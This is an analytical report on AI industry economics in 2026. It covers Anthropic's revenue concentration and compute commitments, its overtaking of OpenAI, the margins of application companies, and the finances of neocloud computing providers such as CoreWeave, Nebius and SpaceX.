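No single customer provided more than 10 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The five largest together provided about 25 percent, or $8.3 billion. Their share fell to 21 percent in the third quarter, according to Sacra's figures, which implies that it was about 29 percent in the first half.

The rest of the customer base is broad. More than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 in the year to September and together accounted for 74 percent of revenue. About 250 of them spent $10 million or more. About 40 million smaller customers supplied the remaining 26 percent.

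Large companies could afford to spend much more. Half of the Fortune 500 pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, according to *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026). Their third-quarter spending on Anthropic was less than 0.1 percent of their total expenses.

In September, customers who had been with Anthropic a year earlier were paying, as a group, about nine times what they had paid then, a net revenue retention of about 900 percent. That increase reflects how easily customers can expand their use of Claude, and most of them can cut it just as easily.

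Some of Anthropic's revenue is less secure because the company would lose it if it fully enforced its own terms. Customers who were breaking those terms supplied 5 to 7 percent of revenue, or around $2 billion, in the first nine months of 2026. Some outside experts cited in Fried's article believe that much of this came from distillation, which means querying a model a huge number of times to train another one.

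Anthropic also depends on other companies to reach its customers. About $8 billion, nearly half of its revenue in the first half of 2026, came through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are both its suppliers and its competitors. A customer who buys Claude through one of these marketplaces can often switch to another company's model without opening a new account.

### Short contracts and long commitments

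Customers who pay by usage supplied 79 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and subscribers supplied the rest. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that many contracts allow customers to use less or leave with little or no notice. Sacra cites a *Forbes* report that Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market.

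Anthropic's own obligations last much longer. By November 10 it had $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing power and the infrastructure to support it:

| Period | Committed spending |
|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion |
| After 2030, nearly all by 2045 | $449.3 billion |

The total had been $895.4 billion eight days earlier. It also leaves out an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in payments for computing power, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Google's technology accounts for a large part of the commitments. Anthropic has promised about $121 billion to Google's cloud business and about $161 billion to lease systems that use Google's chips, on five-year terms, through the chip company Broadcom.

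Some of these contracts are "take-or-pay", so Anthropic owes a minimum amount even if it uses less capacity. This makes a fall in sales much more damaging. Suppose a lab has $100 of revenue, $60 of computing costs and $30 of other costs, and its revenue then falls by a fifth:

| | Before the fall | After, if computing costs fall with use | After, if computing costs are fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $80 | $80 |
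| Computing | $60 | $48 | $60 |
| Other costs | $30 | $30 | $30 |
| Profit | $10 | $2 | –$10 |

Anthropic could get into difficulty even if its sales don't fall, because it made its computing commitments on the assumption that sales would grow. The commitments average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030, well above its October run rate of $81 billion. To keep computing at 58 percent of revenue, as in the third quarter, Anthropic would need about $202 billion of revenue a year, or 2.5 times that run rate. Its run rate grew by about 25 percent between the end of July and the end of October. It would reach $202 billion in just over a year if it kept growing by 25 percent a quarter, or in about four years if it grew by 25 percent a year.

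The company has enough money to survive a bad year or two. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, about twice the payments due over the following twelve months. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2026. CBS News reports that it then raised $81.3 billion in its November share sale. The risk of running out of money is greater from 2028 onward, when annual payments are larger and investors may be less willing to cover a shortfall.

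Contracted sales offer much less protection. Anthropic has been trying to move businesses onto multi-year contracts that they can't cancel and that require minimum spending in exchange for lower prices. At the end of September, customers had committed to $13.8 billion of future purchases. That is about two months of sales at the October run rate, and a fifth of what Anthropic owes for computing power and infrastructure over the next year. These commitments grew more slowly than revenue during the third quarter, by 28 percent compared with 47 percent.

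Anthropic could respond to weaker demand by spending less on research. Kahn puts the direct cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, about a quarter of Anthropic's $8.9 billion spending on computing and infrastructure. Most of the rest presumably went on developing models. (Kahn's figure for research computing, $9.7 billion, is larger than that total, so it probably includes other research costs.) But a lab that gets four-fifths of its revenue from recent models can't cut model development for long without losing customers, and the cuts wouldn't cancel contracts it has already signed.

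The commitments also help labs avoid renting capacity at short notice, which is expensive. Anthropic lost money in the third quarter largely because it had reserved too little capacity and had to rent more this way. It says that its long-term capacity will replace these short-term contracts as new data centers open. Reserving too much capacity would become costly only if growth slowed.

Some of the planned spending is flexible too. Anthropic rents computing power from SpaceX, and its payments could reach $3.1 billion a month and $120.5 billion in total through 2029. Either company can end the deal with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic could drop the capacity if demand fell, but SpaceX could also take it away while demand was high.

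OpenAI has no comparable prospectus, and Parekh expects its share sale next year. Augment Pulse, a share-trading platform's newsletter, cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had an operating margin of about –122 percent in the first quarter of 2026, meaning it spent about $2.22 for every dollar of revenue. Anthropic spent $1.35 per dollar of revenue in the same quarter, so OpenAI depended more heavily on investors' money then.

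### How Anthropic overtook OpenAI

At the start of 2024, OpenAI's revenue was more than twenty times Anthropic's. At the end of 2025, it was still more than twice Anthropic's. Anthropic then pulled ahead within about six months.

The coding tool Claude Code accounts for much of Anthropic's revenue growth. Anthropic launched it in February 2025 and made it generally available that May, while OpenAI's competing tools arrived in April and May. In a February 2026 funding announcement, Anthropic said Claude Code's run-rate revenue was more than $2.5 billion, over twice its level at the start of the year. Coding agents use many more tokens than chat assistants, and most of Anthropic's customers pay by the token.

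Anthropic probably overtook OpenAI in revenue in the second quarter of 2026, although their different accounting methods make it hard to date the change exactly. In the first quarter OpenAI had about $5.7 billion of revenue, according to the report that Augment Pulse relays, and Anthropic had $4.7 billion. OpenAI was ahead even though its method gives a lower figure. In the second quarter Anthropic's revenue jumped to $11.6 billion, while OpenAI's run rate of a little over $30 billion around the start of June works out at about $7.5 billion a quarter. The restated figures from September suggest that OpenAI's revenue would be about 40 percent higher by Anthropic's method, or about $10.5 billion for the quarter. Anthropic would still be ahead on that basis, but by much less than the published figures suggest.

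By September, OpenAI and Anthropic had similar revenue run rates. OpenAI's restated figure was about $70 billion, while Anthropic's was $65 billion at the end of July and $81 billion at the end of October, so it isn't certain which was ahead that month.

OpenAI had been catching up. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows the AI industry closely, says that Anthropic struggled in the third quarter relative to OpenAI and other competitors. Users disliked several versions of Claude Opus, Anthropic's data-retention rules discouraged some customers from using its Fable model, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Mowshowitz expected Anthropic's growth to recover in the fourth quarter, and the October run rate is consistent with that.

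Many businesses buy from both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new models come out, according to Sacra. The labs can also rank differently by usage than by revenue. In mid-August, Anthropic had the higher revenue, but OpenAI's low-priced GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third by tokens and Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models.

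Anthropic's rise shows that a market dominated by two firms can still be competitive. OpenAI's share of the two labs' combined revenue run rate fell from about 85 percent in January 2025 to about 38 percent in August 2026, though the later figure would be somewhat higher if both labs used the same accounting method.

Anthropic's overtaking of OpenAI is much weaker evidence that a newcomer could do the same. Customers moved from one well-funded frontier lab to another. Anthropic already had leading models when it overtook OpenAI, and it had raised $141 billion by the end of June 2026.

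### The two-firm share and the other labs

OpenAI and Anthropic received about 35 percent of all spending on generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, the quarter in which the dates of the revenue and spending figures best match. Their combined revenue was about $10.4 billion, and DeLong, drawing on Exponential View's report, put total spending at roughly $30 billion.

That calculation still combines OpenAI's net revenue with Anthropic's gross revenue. In September, OpenAI's revenue would have been 40 percent higher by Anthropic's method. Applying the same adjustment to the quarter raises OpenAI's revenue to about $8 billion and the two firms' combined share to 42 percent. This estimate is better because the market total also counts what customers pay before cloud companies take their cut. It is still approximate, because the 40 percent adjustment comes from a later month and OpenAI's revenue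 comes from a press report.

Google is the hardest competitor to compare by revenue because it doesn't publish a separate figure for its Gemini models. It sells them through its cloud business and builds them into products such as Search and Android. The Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in August 2026, when ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users. These figures suggest that Google is a much larger competitor than any other lab outside the top two, but they can't be converted into revenue.

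Mistral, xAI and the Chinese labs were each still earning less than $1 billion a year when Epoch AI counted their revenue. SpaceX, which has since acquired xAI, may now earn far more from supplying computing power to Anthropic, a competitor, than xAI was earning from its own models. At $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic's payments would come to about $37 billion a year. Epoch AI's count gives no separate revenue for Meta's competing Muse models.

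Revenue can understate how much a lab's models are used, especially for the Chinese labs. Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 with open weights, so other companies can run it and charge for it. Fireworks, a US company, sells access to Kimi K3 on machines in the United States, and Cursor built its Composer 2.5 coding model on an earlier Kimi model. Fireworks and Cursor record the sales to their customers, even though Moonshot trained the underlying models.

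## How are companies that build on other firms' models doing?

Eight well-known application companies together take in about $4.1 billion a year, roughly a twentieth of Anthropic's run rate. The largest is growing faster than Anthropic, but at least one of the others has slowed. They spend a large share of their revenue on model use, so their margins tend to be much lower than those of ordinary software companies.

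### Revenue at eight companies

Cognition, which makes a coding agent called Devin, has the most revenue of the eight. Its run rate rose from $492 million in May 2026 to almost $900 million in early September, according to Cognition's *Do it all with Devin* (2026). On December 3, Cognition (2026) reported a run rate of more than $1.4 billion. That is an increase of over half in three months, while Anthropic's run rate grew by about a quarter in the three months to October.

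Lovable's software builds apps and websites from a written description, and most of its users aren't programmers. Its annual revenue was $500 million in June (Stan, 2026, *Lovable*) and $600 million in late September (Constantin, 2026, *'Now you can have an agent navigate it'*). In mid-November, Verna (2026, *How did Lovable grow so fast?*) still gave it as "over $600 million." Verna is responsible for growth at Lovable and had an incentive to publish a higher figure, so growth has probably slowed.

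Harvey's legal software brings in more than $400 million a year, about twice as much as in March, according to *Harvey closes a $550M round at a $15.6bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation* (Ambrogi, 2026) cites a LinkedIn post by cofounder Winston Weinberg that gives the same figure. Sierra's *Series F (Building the digital front door)* (2026) also reports more than $400 million, from AI agents for customer service.

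The figures for the other four companies come from DVC, which has invested in two of them, Perplexity and Higgsfield. Several of the eight report annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of their current subscriptions and contracts. This measure is close to a run rate.

| Company | Product | Annual revenue | Date (2026) | Earlier figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognition | Coding agent | over $1.4 billion | December | $492 million in May |
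| Lovable | App building | over $600 million | November | $500 million in June |
| Perplexity | AI search | about $420 million | Spring | |
| Sierra | Customer service | over $400 million | November | |
| Harvey | Legal work | over $400 million | September | about half as much in March |
| ElevenLabs | Synthetic voices | $330 million | Spring | |
| Higgsfield | Video generation | about $300 million | Spring | |
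| Replit | App building | $253 million | Spring | $150 million in 2025 |
| Total | | about $4.1 billion | | |

Anthropic's run rate was $81 billion at the end of October, about 20 times the total for all eight. It had grown by $16 billion in three months, so Anthropic was adding the equivalent of all eight companies about every three weeks. The four spring figures are out of date, but even if those companies have doubled their revenue since, the total would be only $5.4 billion. ElevenLabs also trains its own voice models, so it depends less on other firms' models than the rest. (Cursor, with more than $2 billion in February, would have led the table, but SpaceX has since bought it.)

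Glean, which makes a search tool for companies' internal documents, and Abridge, whose software writes up doctors' appointments, are probably smaller than Cognition. The Menlo Ventures report *2025* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025) put business spending on agent platforms at $750 million that year, in a market Glean shared with Salesforce, Writer and others. Spending on medical note-taking software was $600 million, and Microsoft's Nuance led that market, ahead of Abridge.

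### The rest of the application layer

In December 2025 Tully and colleagues counted at least 10 AI products with more than $1 billion of annual recurring revenue and 50 with more than $100 million. If the 50 include the 10, their combined revenue was at least $14 billion. Many application companies have clearly found paying customers, but the count is limited evidence of how independent companies are doing, because it includes the labs' own products, and the labs' sales of model access to developers lead the list.

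Few of the products above $1 billion could have come from independent application companies. In DVC's ranking from the following spring, the only names above that level outside OpenAI and Anthropic were Cursor and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot, for which DVC gives conflicting figures of "$500M+" and "$2B+". Menlo Ventures also invests in both model developers and application companies. It has invested in Anthropic, and it co-led Lovable's funding round in August, according to Reuters' *Vibe-coding startup Lovable raises $400 million at $13.3 billion valuation* (2026).

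Estimates of the application layer's total revenue vary widely. In July 2026, Catalyst estimated it at $50–70 billion, including companies such as Palantir and Databricks that sold data software long before generative AI. DVC counts only $5–8 billion, leaving out the labs and some companies that generate music, video or voices.

DeLong puts application companies' value added at $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026. If they keep about 40 cents of each dollar of revenue, their revenue would be about $25 billion a year, a total between the two. The eight companies in the table would then account for at most about a sixth of the layer, so comparing them with Anthropic understates the size of the application business.

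Catalyst estimates that application companies pay the labs about $25 billion a year, more than a quarter of the revenue it attributes to the labs. This makes application companies important customers of the labs as well as competitors.

### When cheaper tokens mean lower margins

Suppose an application company charges a customer a flat $100 and pays $60 for model use. Its gross margin is 40 percent. Then the price of tokens falls by half, but the company replaces its chat assistant with an agent that uses three times as many. The model cost becomes:

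$60 × ½ × 3 = $90

The margin falls to 10 percent even though tokens are cheaper. With the price halved, the margin improves only if token use less than doubles, and the company loses money if use rises to more than 3.3 times its original level.

Token prices may not even fall for a company that always uses the newest model. The lowest price for a model as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, fell from $37.50 per million tokens that year to $0.14 in 2025, according to DVC. But OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-5 in 2025, about the same as for GPT-4o at its launch in 2024, according to *Why AI Value Won't Just Accrue to Foundational Models* by the private equity firm EQT. If the company in the example triples its token use and the price doesn't fall, it spends $180 on models for $100 of revenue.

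One remedy is to send easier work to cheaper models. If half of the agent's tokens go to a model that costs a fifth as much, the $90 bill falls to $54 ($45 + $9) and the margin recovers to 46 percent. Stanciuc reports that Harvey sends each task to the cheapest model that can do it well and has adapted Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 for legal work. Andrew Lewis, a director at EQT, says the companies it owns mostly use open-source or very cheap models because they process so much material. The savings are smaller when much of the work needs the best model available.

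Companies can also use fewer tokens for the same work. Cognition says it has made Devin sessions up to 40 percent more cost-efficient. If that means a 40 percent lower model cost, a saving of that size would also cut the $90 bill to $54, although competition could force a company to pass the saving on to customers. Since September, the number of Devin's code changes that customers accept each day has risen 95 percent, while Cognition's revenue run rate has risen about 56 percent. Its revenue per accepted change has therefore fallen about a fifth.

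Usage-based pricing passes the extra cost to the customer. If the company keeps the same markup, it charges $150 for $90 of model use, and its margin stays at 40 percent. But the customer might refuse to pay 50 percent more. If the customer limits spending to $100, the company can provide only $60 of model use, which now buys twice as many tokens as before instead of three times as many.

Sierra charges for results, such as a solved problem, a paid insurance claim or a subscriber who decides not to cancel. Suppose a similar company charges $2 per solved problem, and its agent solves 50 of every 100 it receives. Revenue is $100 and model use costs $60, so the margin is 40 percent. If a new version of the agent raises that cost to $90 but solves 75 problems, revenue rises to $150 and the margin stays the same. If it still solves only 50, the margin falls to 10 percent.

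| Case | Revenue | Model cost | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $100 | $60 | 40% |
| Token price halves, use triples | $100 | $90 | 10% |
| Same, with half the tokens sent to a cheaper model | $100 | $54 | 46% |
| Same, with usage-based prices | $150 | $90 | 40% |
| Same, charging for results, 75 solved | $150 | $90 | 40% |
| Same, charging for results, 50 solved | $100 | $90 | 10% |

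A company that charges for results keeps the savings when token prices fall, at least until a competitor offers a lower fee, but it also bears the cost of every failed attempt. It must agree with its customers on what counts as success. Chargebee, which sells billing software, says in an advertisement in Verna's newsletter that a measure both sides accept is hard to find, especially when model costs are unpredictable.

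### Margins and retention

DVC gives gross margins for several AI products:

| Product | Gross margin |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | over 50% |
| Cursor | about 35% |
| Higgsfield | over 30% |
| Lovable | 20–40% |
| GitHub Copilot | 0–15% |
| Ordinary business software | 70–85% |

These are an investor's estimates, and the margin estimate for Perplexity looks high. According to Catalyst, Perplexity has agreed to spend $750 million over three years on Microsoft's cloud. That averages $250 million a year, or about 60 percent of its spring revenue. If all of that spending went to serving customers, its margin at that revenue would be at most about 40 percent. The margin could be higher if Perplexity has grown since or uses some of the capacity for other purposes.

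Some startups leave the cost of serving free users out of their margins, according to a report by The Information that EQT cites. A company with $100 of revenue that spends $45 on models for paying customers and $20 on models for free users could report a margin of 55 percent, but it would have only $35 left to pay for everything else.

A company with a low gross margin can still make a profit if it has few employees. Lovable had 146 staff in June, according to Stan, or about $3.4 million of revenue per employee. At a margin of 30 percent, it would have had about $1 million of gross profit per employee to cover salaries, marketing and other costs.

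Cognition is spending heavily to grow. The Information's *Inside Cognition's Booming Growth, High Cash Burn* reported in August that revenue was surging at Cognition and several other application companies despite competition from OpenAI and Anthropic. Investors have covered much of application companies' spending so far. Catalyst estimates that they raised $100–150 billion from 2024 to 2026. Anthropic alone had raised about as much.

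Fast growth can hide poor customer retention. Two companies could both grow their revenue from $100 to $200 in a year, even if one kept all its customers and won $100 of new business while the other lost half its existing customers' spending and won $150. The second company would shrink quickly if new customers stopped coming.

Application companies publish growth figures far more readily than retention rates, so the evidence on retention is mostly indirect. Harvey had 1,300 customers in March and more than 3,000 in September, according to Stanciuc. Revenue doubled over that period, so average annual revenue per customer fell from about $154,000 to about $133,000. Harvey is therefore growing mainly by signing up new customers, whereas Anthropic's existing customers were spending nine times as much in September as a year earlier.

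Stanciuc argues that law firms are unlikely to keep paying for software they don't use. That is reasonable, but more than half of Harvey's customers have joined since March. If they signed one-year contracts, they would not yet have had to decide whether to renew.

Customers have a strong reason to stay if the savings are as large as sellers say. Cognition says that Citi uses its coding agent, Devin, across 14,000 engineers and gets back more than 20 times what it spends. If so, Cognition receives less than 5 percent of the benefit as revenue and even less as profit. Citi would have little reason to drop Devin for ordinary software, but it could switch to another coding agent that offered similar savings for less.

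### Established software companies

A third group, which includes Microsoft and Salesforce, had large software businesses before generative AI and can sell AI features to customers who already store documents and sales records with them. According to DVC, Microsoft charges $15 per user per month for Agent 365, a tool for managing a company's AI agents. A customer that buys it for 10,000 employees pays $1.8 million a year and doesn't need to approve a new supplier.

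These companies can also sell AI at a very low margin to protect the rest of their business. DVC attributes GitHub Copilot's margin of 0–15 percent to a subsidy meant to keep customers from leaving. A startup with nothing else to sell can match such prices only as long as its investors are willing to fund it.

Startups are gaining ground on established companies despite those companies' advantages. Tully and colleagues estimate that startups' share of business spending on AI applications rose from 36 percent in 2024 to 63 percent in 2025. The share was 78 percent in sales software, where startups such as Clay analyze web pages, emails and other material that isn't in Salesforce's customer database. Established companies kept the lead in IT and data science, where customers care more about reliability and links to existing systems.

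OpenAI and Anthropic probably count as startups in those figures, so part of the shift comes from the labs' own sales. General-purpose assistants, led by ChatGPT Enterprise, Claude for Work and Microsoft Copilot, were the largest category, accounting for $7.2 billion of the $19 billion that businesses spent on AI applications. Established companies' share fell, but the report's growth rates imply that their AI application revenue rose from about $2.9 billion to $7.1 billion.

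EQT expects established companies to do better as models become similar and good enough for most business tasks. Its main example is Waystar, a company it partly owns that processes hospitals' insurance claims. A new competitor could buy access to the same models, but it would still have to build Waystar's connections to insurers and deal with health-care rules. This argument is strongest in specialized industries. By the time EQT made it, shares in Salesforce, Adobe and several other sellers of general business software had fallen by more than 20 percent in 2025.

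Salesforce's AI products were bringing in about $800 million a year by spring 2026, according to DVC. Sierra reached half that amount by November without existing customers to sell to. An existing customer base evidently helps, but a startup with a good enough product can still win some of the world's largest banks and insurers as customers.

### Will specialized companies last?

Aaron Levie, who runs the business-software company Box, argues that AI's value is spreading to specialized companies. Box sells AI features and would benefit if he is right. Buying habits give his view some support. Businesses bought 76 percent of their AI applications in 2025, up from 53 percent a year earlier, and built the rest themselves, according to Tully and colleagues. Companies that seriously considered an AI product put it into use 47 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for ordinary software.

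Investors also seem to agree with Levie. Sierra's November funding round valued it at $30 billion, or about 75 times its annual revenue. The ratio was about 56 for Cognition and 39 for Harvey, while Anthropic's closing value on its first day of trading was about 21 times its October run rate. Investors at these prices expect application companies to grow fast and improve their margins, but neither is guaranteed.

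Spending data are less favorable to him. Businesses spent $3.5 billion on AI products for particular industries in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2024. But all business spending on generative AI grew about as fast, so the specialized companies selling these products took roughly a tenth of the total in both years, without clearly gaining share.

The combined revenue of Cognition and Lovable, the two largest companies in the table, grew from about $1 billion in May and June 2026 to about $2 billion by early December. Cognition accounted for about 90 percent of that increase. Anthropic's revenue grew at nearly the same pace, from $47 billion in May to $81 billion in October.

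Jeff McMillan, founder of McMillanAI, makes the opposite case in TechRadar's *Bad news*. He expects most of the more than 70,000 AI companies to disappear within five years. He compares them with the roughly 50,000 internet startups that Americans founded between 1998 and 2002. About 1,700 internet companies went public, and fewer than ten became lasting giants. The same proportions would give about 2,400 public AI companies and at most 14 giants.

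The revenue figures for well-known companies can't be used to test this prediction, because failing companies rarely announce their sales. McMillan is probably right that most of the 70,000 companies will fail, as most startups do. But Levie could still be right, because even if 99 percent of them closed, the remaining 700 could earn a large share of the industry's profit.

McMillan's own account of cloud computing partly supports Levie. Three companies came to control about two-thirds of the cloud market and absorbed most of the firms that sold cloud management tools, while thousands of other companies built profitable software on top of the cloud. Something similar may be starting in AI, where Harvey has bought Guardrails AI, a startup that makes security tools for agents.

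However, cloud software companies' higher margins gave them much more room to cut prices. Suppose one company has a gross margin of 80 percent and another has 35 percent, and both spend $30 of every $100 in revenue on staff, marketing and new products. If both cut prices by 10 percent, the first makes a profit of $40 and the second loses $5.

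## Do the firms that supply computing power keep the profits?

CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, nearly tripled its revenue in a year but lost $709 million in the third quarter of 2026. Nvidia, which supplies CoreWeave's chips, keeps roughly three-quarters of its data-center revenue as gross profit. Both firms benefit from the shortage of computing power, but Nvidia is paid when it delivers a chip, while CoreWeave has to earn back the chip's cost over several years and pay interest in the meantime.

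### How a neocloud makes money

A neocloud borrows money, buys chips and rents them out on contracts that usually last several years. It makes a profit if it recovers the cost before the chips lose their value.

Suppose it borrows $100 at 10 percent interest to buy equipment. A customer pays $45 a year for three years, and electricity, space and staff cost $15 a year. The neocloud uses the remaining $30 to pay interest and then to repay the loan. When the contract ends, it still owes about $34, so the outcome depends on what the three-year-old chips can earn next:

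| Yearly rent from year four | Position after six years |
|---|---|
| Falls by half, to $22.50 | still owes $20 |
| Stays at $45 | has $52 |
| Rises by a fifth, to $54 | has $80 |

A five-year contract at $45 would repay the loan before the contract ended, whatever happened to rents afterward. Lenders therefore care a great deal about how long the contract lasts and whether the customer can pay.

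If a construction delay leaves a building without power and the chips sit idle for six months, the neocloud owes another $5 of interest before it earns anything. CoreWeave was short of data centers with working power connections in late 2025, according to Parameter.

### CoreWeave's third quarter

CoreWeave can look very profitable or heavily loss-making, depending on which line of its accounts one reads. One common measure is adjusted EBITDA, which is profit before interest, tax, depreciation and some other items, such as stock-based pay. CoreWeave's was $2.26 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or 62 percent of revenue. It then recorded $1.89 billion of depreciation and amortization. The revenue, operating income, interest and net loss come from Dina (2026), in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*, and two of the lines below follow by subtraction:

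| Third quarter of 2026 | Amount | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.66 billion | 100% |
| Adjusted EBITDA | $2.26 billion | 62% |
| After depreciation | $0.37 billion | 10% |
| Operating income, after stock-based pay and other items | $0.21 billion | 6% |
| After $846 million of interest | –$0.64 billion | –17% |
| Net result | –$0.71 billion | –19% |

EBITDA is a poor guide to whether the business makes money, because it leaves out the cost of the chips, which are most of what a neocloud sells. Operating income subtracts that cost. CoreWeave's was slightly positive, but its interest bill was four times as large, so lenders took the whole operating profit and shareholders were left with a loss.

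A fast-growing neocloud pays for buildings and equipment before customers start using them, so its margins could improve as new sites open. Fortune (2026) reports that CoreWeave's adjusted operating margin was 5 percent in the second quarter, or $128 million on revenue of $2.58 billion, and then doubled to 10 percent.

The longer-term trend is less encouraging. The same margin was 21 percent in the third quarter of 2024 and 16 percent in the third quarter of 2025, according to a company release on Business Wire. CoreWeave's revenue, adjusted EBITDA and interest all grew about 2.7-fold between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, while its net loss grew more than sixfold.

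The company's backlog of contracted future revenue rose from $104 billion in June to $132.5 billion in September, compared with $46.9 billion of debt. But it still has to buy many of the chips it needs to fulfill those contracts, and it plans to spend $37–39 billion on equipment and buildings this year, almost three times its expected revenue.

### How long does a chip last?

Depreciation depends on an estimate of how long the equipment will remain useful. CoreWeave spreads the cost of its servers over six years. If all of its third-quarter depreciation came from equipment on that schedule, a different estimate would have changed the operating result as follows:

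| Assumed life | Depreciation | Operating result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight years | $1.42 billion | +$0.68 billion |
| Six years | $1.89 billion | +$0.21 billion |
| Five years | $2.27 billion | –$0.17 billion |
| Four years | $2.84 billion | –$0.74 billion |

The real effect would be somewhat smaller because part of the depreciation covers other assets. Still, a small operating profit becomes a large loss if the equipment lasts four years. Even if it lasted eight years, the operating profit would not have covered the interest.

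CoreWeave paid the same amount of cash for the chips in every row. But if it assumes the chips will last longer than they do, it reports profits early and has to record a large loss when it retires them.

Current rents suggest that four years is too short. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said in August that older chips were renting at prices last seen years ago. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that rents for the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, were still rising in late November.

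These rents come from a shortage, though. Old chips are holding their value partly because there aren't enough new ones to replace them, and they can stop being worth running long before they break. A data center has a fixed supply of power, and newer chips do more work with it. Tunguz put the average price in CoreWeave's existing contracts at $9 million a year per megawatt, while Nebius, another neocloud, now signs contracts at more than $25 million. If new equipment costs about $40 million per megawatt and lasts five years, replacing the old chips adds $16 million of revenue a year for $8 million of depreciation, plus interest. An owner who could get the new chips would have good reason to remove the old ones as soon as their contract ended.

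### Nebius and customers who pay in advance

Nebius is smaller than CoreWeave and came closer to breaking even. 金融界's *股价跳水！Nebius(NBIS.US)全年营收指引不及预期、明年资本开支指引超400亿美元，难缓AI支出融资担忧* (2026) gives third-quarter revenue of $980.8 million, almost seven times that of a year earlier. Adjusted EBITDA was $465.8 million and operating profit was $50.4 million. The net loss was $37.5 million, after interest of $112.5 million and a one-time charge of $49.5 million on convertible debt, partly offset by other items.

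Nebius reported a net profit of $393.3 million over nine months, but that included $780.6 million from increases in the value of its stakes in other companies. Without those gains, it would have lost about $387 million.

Nebius expects to break even before tax in the fourth quarter of 2027. That forecast assumes that computing equipment lasts five years, according to ServerNews' *+571 % к выручке за год, капзатраты $40–$45 млрд и безубыточность* (2026). Spread over five years, $10 billion of equipment costs $2 billion a year. The annual cost would be $2.5 billion if the equipment lasted four years and $1.7 billion if it lasted six. Nebius plans to spend about $27 billion this year and $40–45 billion next year, so changing the assumed lifespan could easily turn a forecast of zero profit into a gain or loss of more than $1 billion a year.

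Nebius also says that comparable contracts of one to three years now pay back in 19 months, down from 22. This calculation uses revenue without subtracting running costs, so payback looks quicker than it is. If running costs take half of revenue, as they do across the company, roughly, payback takes 38 months, slightly longer than a three-year contract. Established sites probably have better margins, because the company-wide figure includes the cost of expanding.

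The bigger change is that customers have started to pay for the chips in advance. On third-quarter contracts that met Nebius's criteria, prepayments covered more than 100 percent of the related capital spending, up from 50–60 percent in the second quarter. In the earlier example, a customer who paid $100 of its $135 up front would save the neocloud about $24 of interest, leaving it $10 short of recovering its costs after three years instead of $34.

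Prepayment also moves risk to the customer, who could lose the money if the neocloud failed. Customers accept this risk because computing power is scarce, which is good evidence that neoclouds with available capacity have more bargaining power than they did a few months ago. But prepayments don't remove the need to borrow. Nebius expects $17–20 billion of them in 2027, which at the midpoint is less than half of its planned spending. Borrowing against customer contracts should raise the share of spending covered to 75–85 percent, leaving roughly $6–11 billion to raise elsewhere.

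Nebius's shares fell about 10 percent before the market opened on the day it published these plans. Its sales forecast for 2026 was also slightly lower than analysts had expected.

### SpaceX and the 90-day exit

SpaceX has become one of the largest companies renting out AI chips. In June it said in its prospectus that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 to use about 325,000 Nvidia chips. After the first three months, either company could end the agreement with 90 days' notice.

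*Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that Anthropic's prospectus shows the terms have changed since then. Payments are due to reach the full $3.1 billion a month in December, and neither side can give notice on one agreement until January 2027 or on the other until March 2027.

The possible total of $120.5 billion is therefore much larger than the guaranteed amount. If Anthropic gave notice as early as it could, one agreement would end in early April and the other at the end of May. In that case, SpaceX would receive roughly $12 billion to $19 billion from December onward, depending on how the monthly payment is divided between the two agreements.

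Elon Musk wrote in May that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short contract term. SpaceX told regulators that it could easily rent the capacity to someone else because of the shortage. The June price works out at about $5.30 per chip per hour ($1.25 billion ÷ 325,000 chips ÷ 730 hours). By late November, Nvidia's B200 was renting for $9.52 an hour, though the prices aren't directly comparable because many of SpaceX's chips are older models. A supplier that can renegotiate after 90 days benefits when prices rise. If they fell, Anthropic could leave and SpaceX would have to find another tenant at a lower price.

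SpaceX can take that risk more easily than CoreWeave because it also sells rocket launches and satellite internet. Its AI unit made its first profit in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### A few large customers

Anthropic accounted for about 34.5 percent of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, or roughly $5 billion, if Bloomberg correctly identified an unnamed customer. Google pays SpaceX another $920 million a month. Once Anthropic's payments reach their full rate, these two customers will pay SpaceX more in a month than CoreWeave earned from all its customers in the third quarter. SpaceX has also signed a contract worth $1.11 billion a month from December 1 with a customer it hasn't named, according to The News International's *SpaceX landed its fourth billion-dollar AI customer* (2026).

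Specialist neoclouds depend on a similar group of buyers. In 2025 CoreWeave signed a six-year contract with Meta for up to $14.2 billion and expanded its agreement with OpenAI by $6.5 billion. Together, the two deals were worth up to 37 percent of its backlog that September. Nebius signed five-year contracts with Microsoft for $17.4 billion (Oninvest, *Nebius closed a $3 billion deal with Meta*) and with Meta for about $3 billion (Nebius, 2025).

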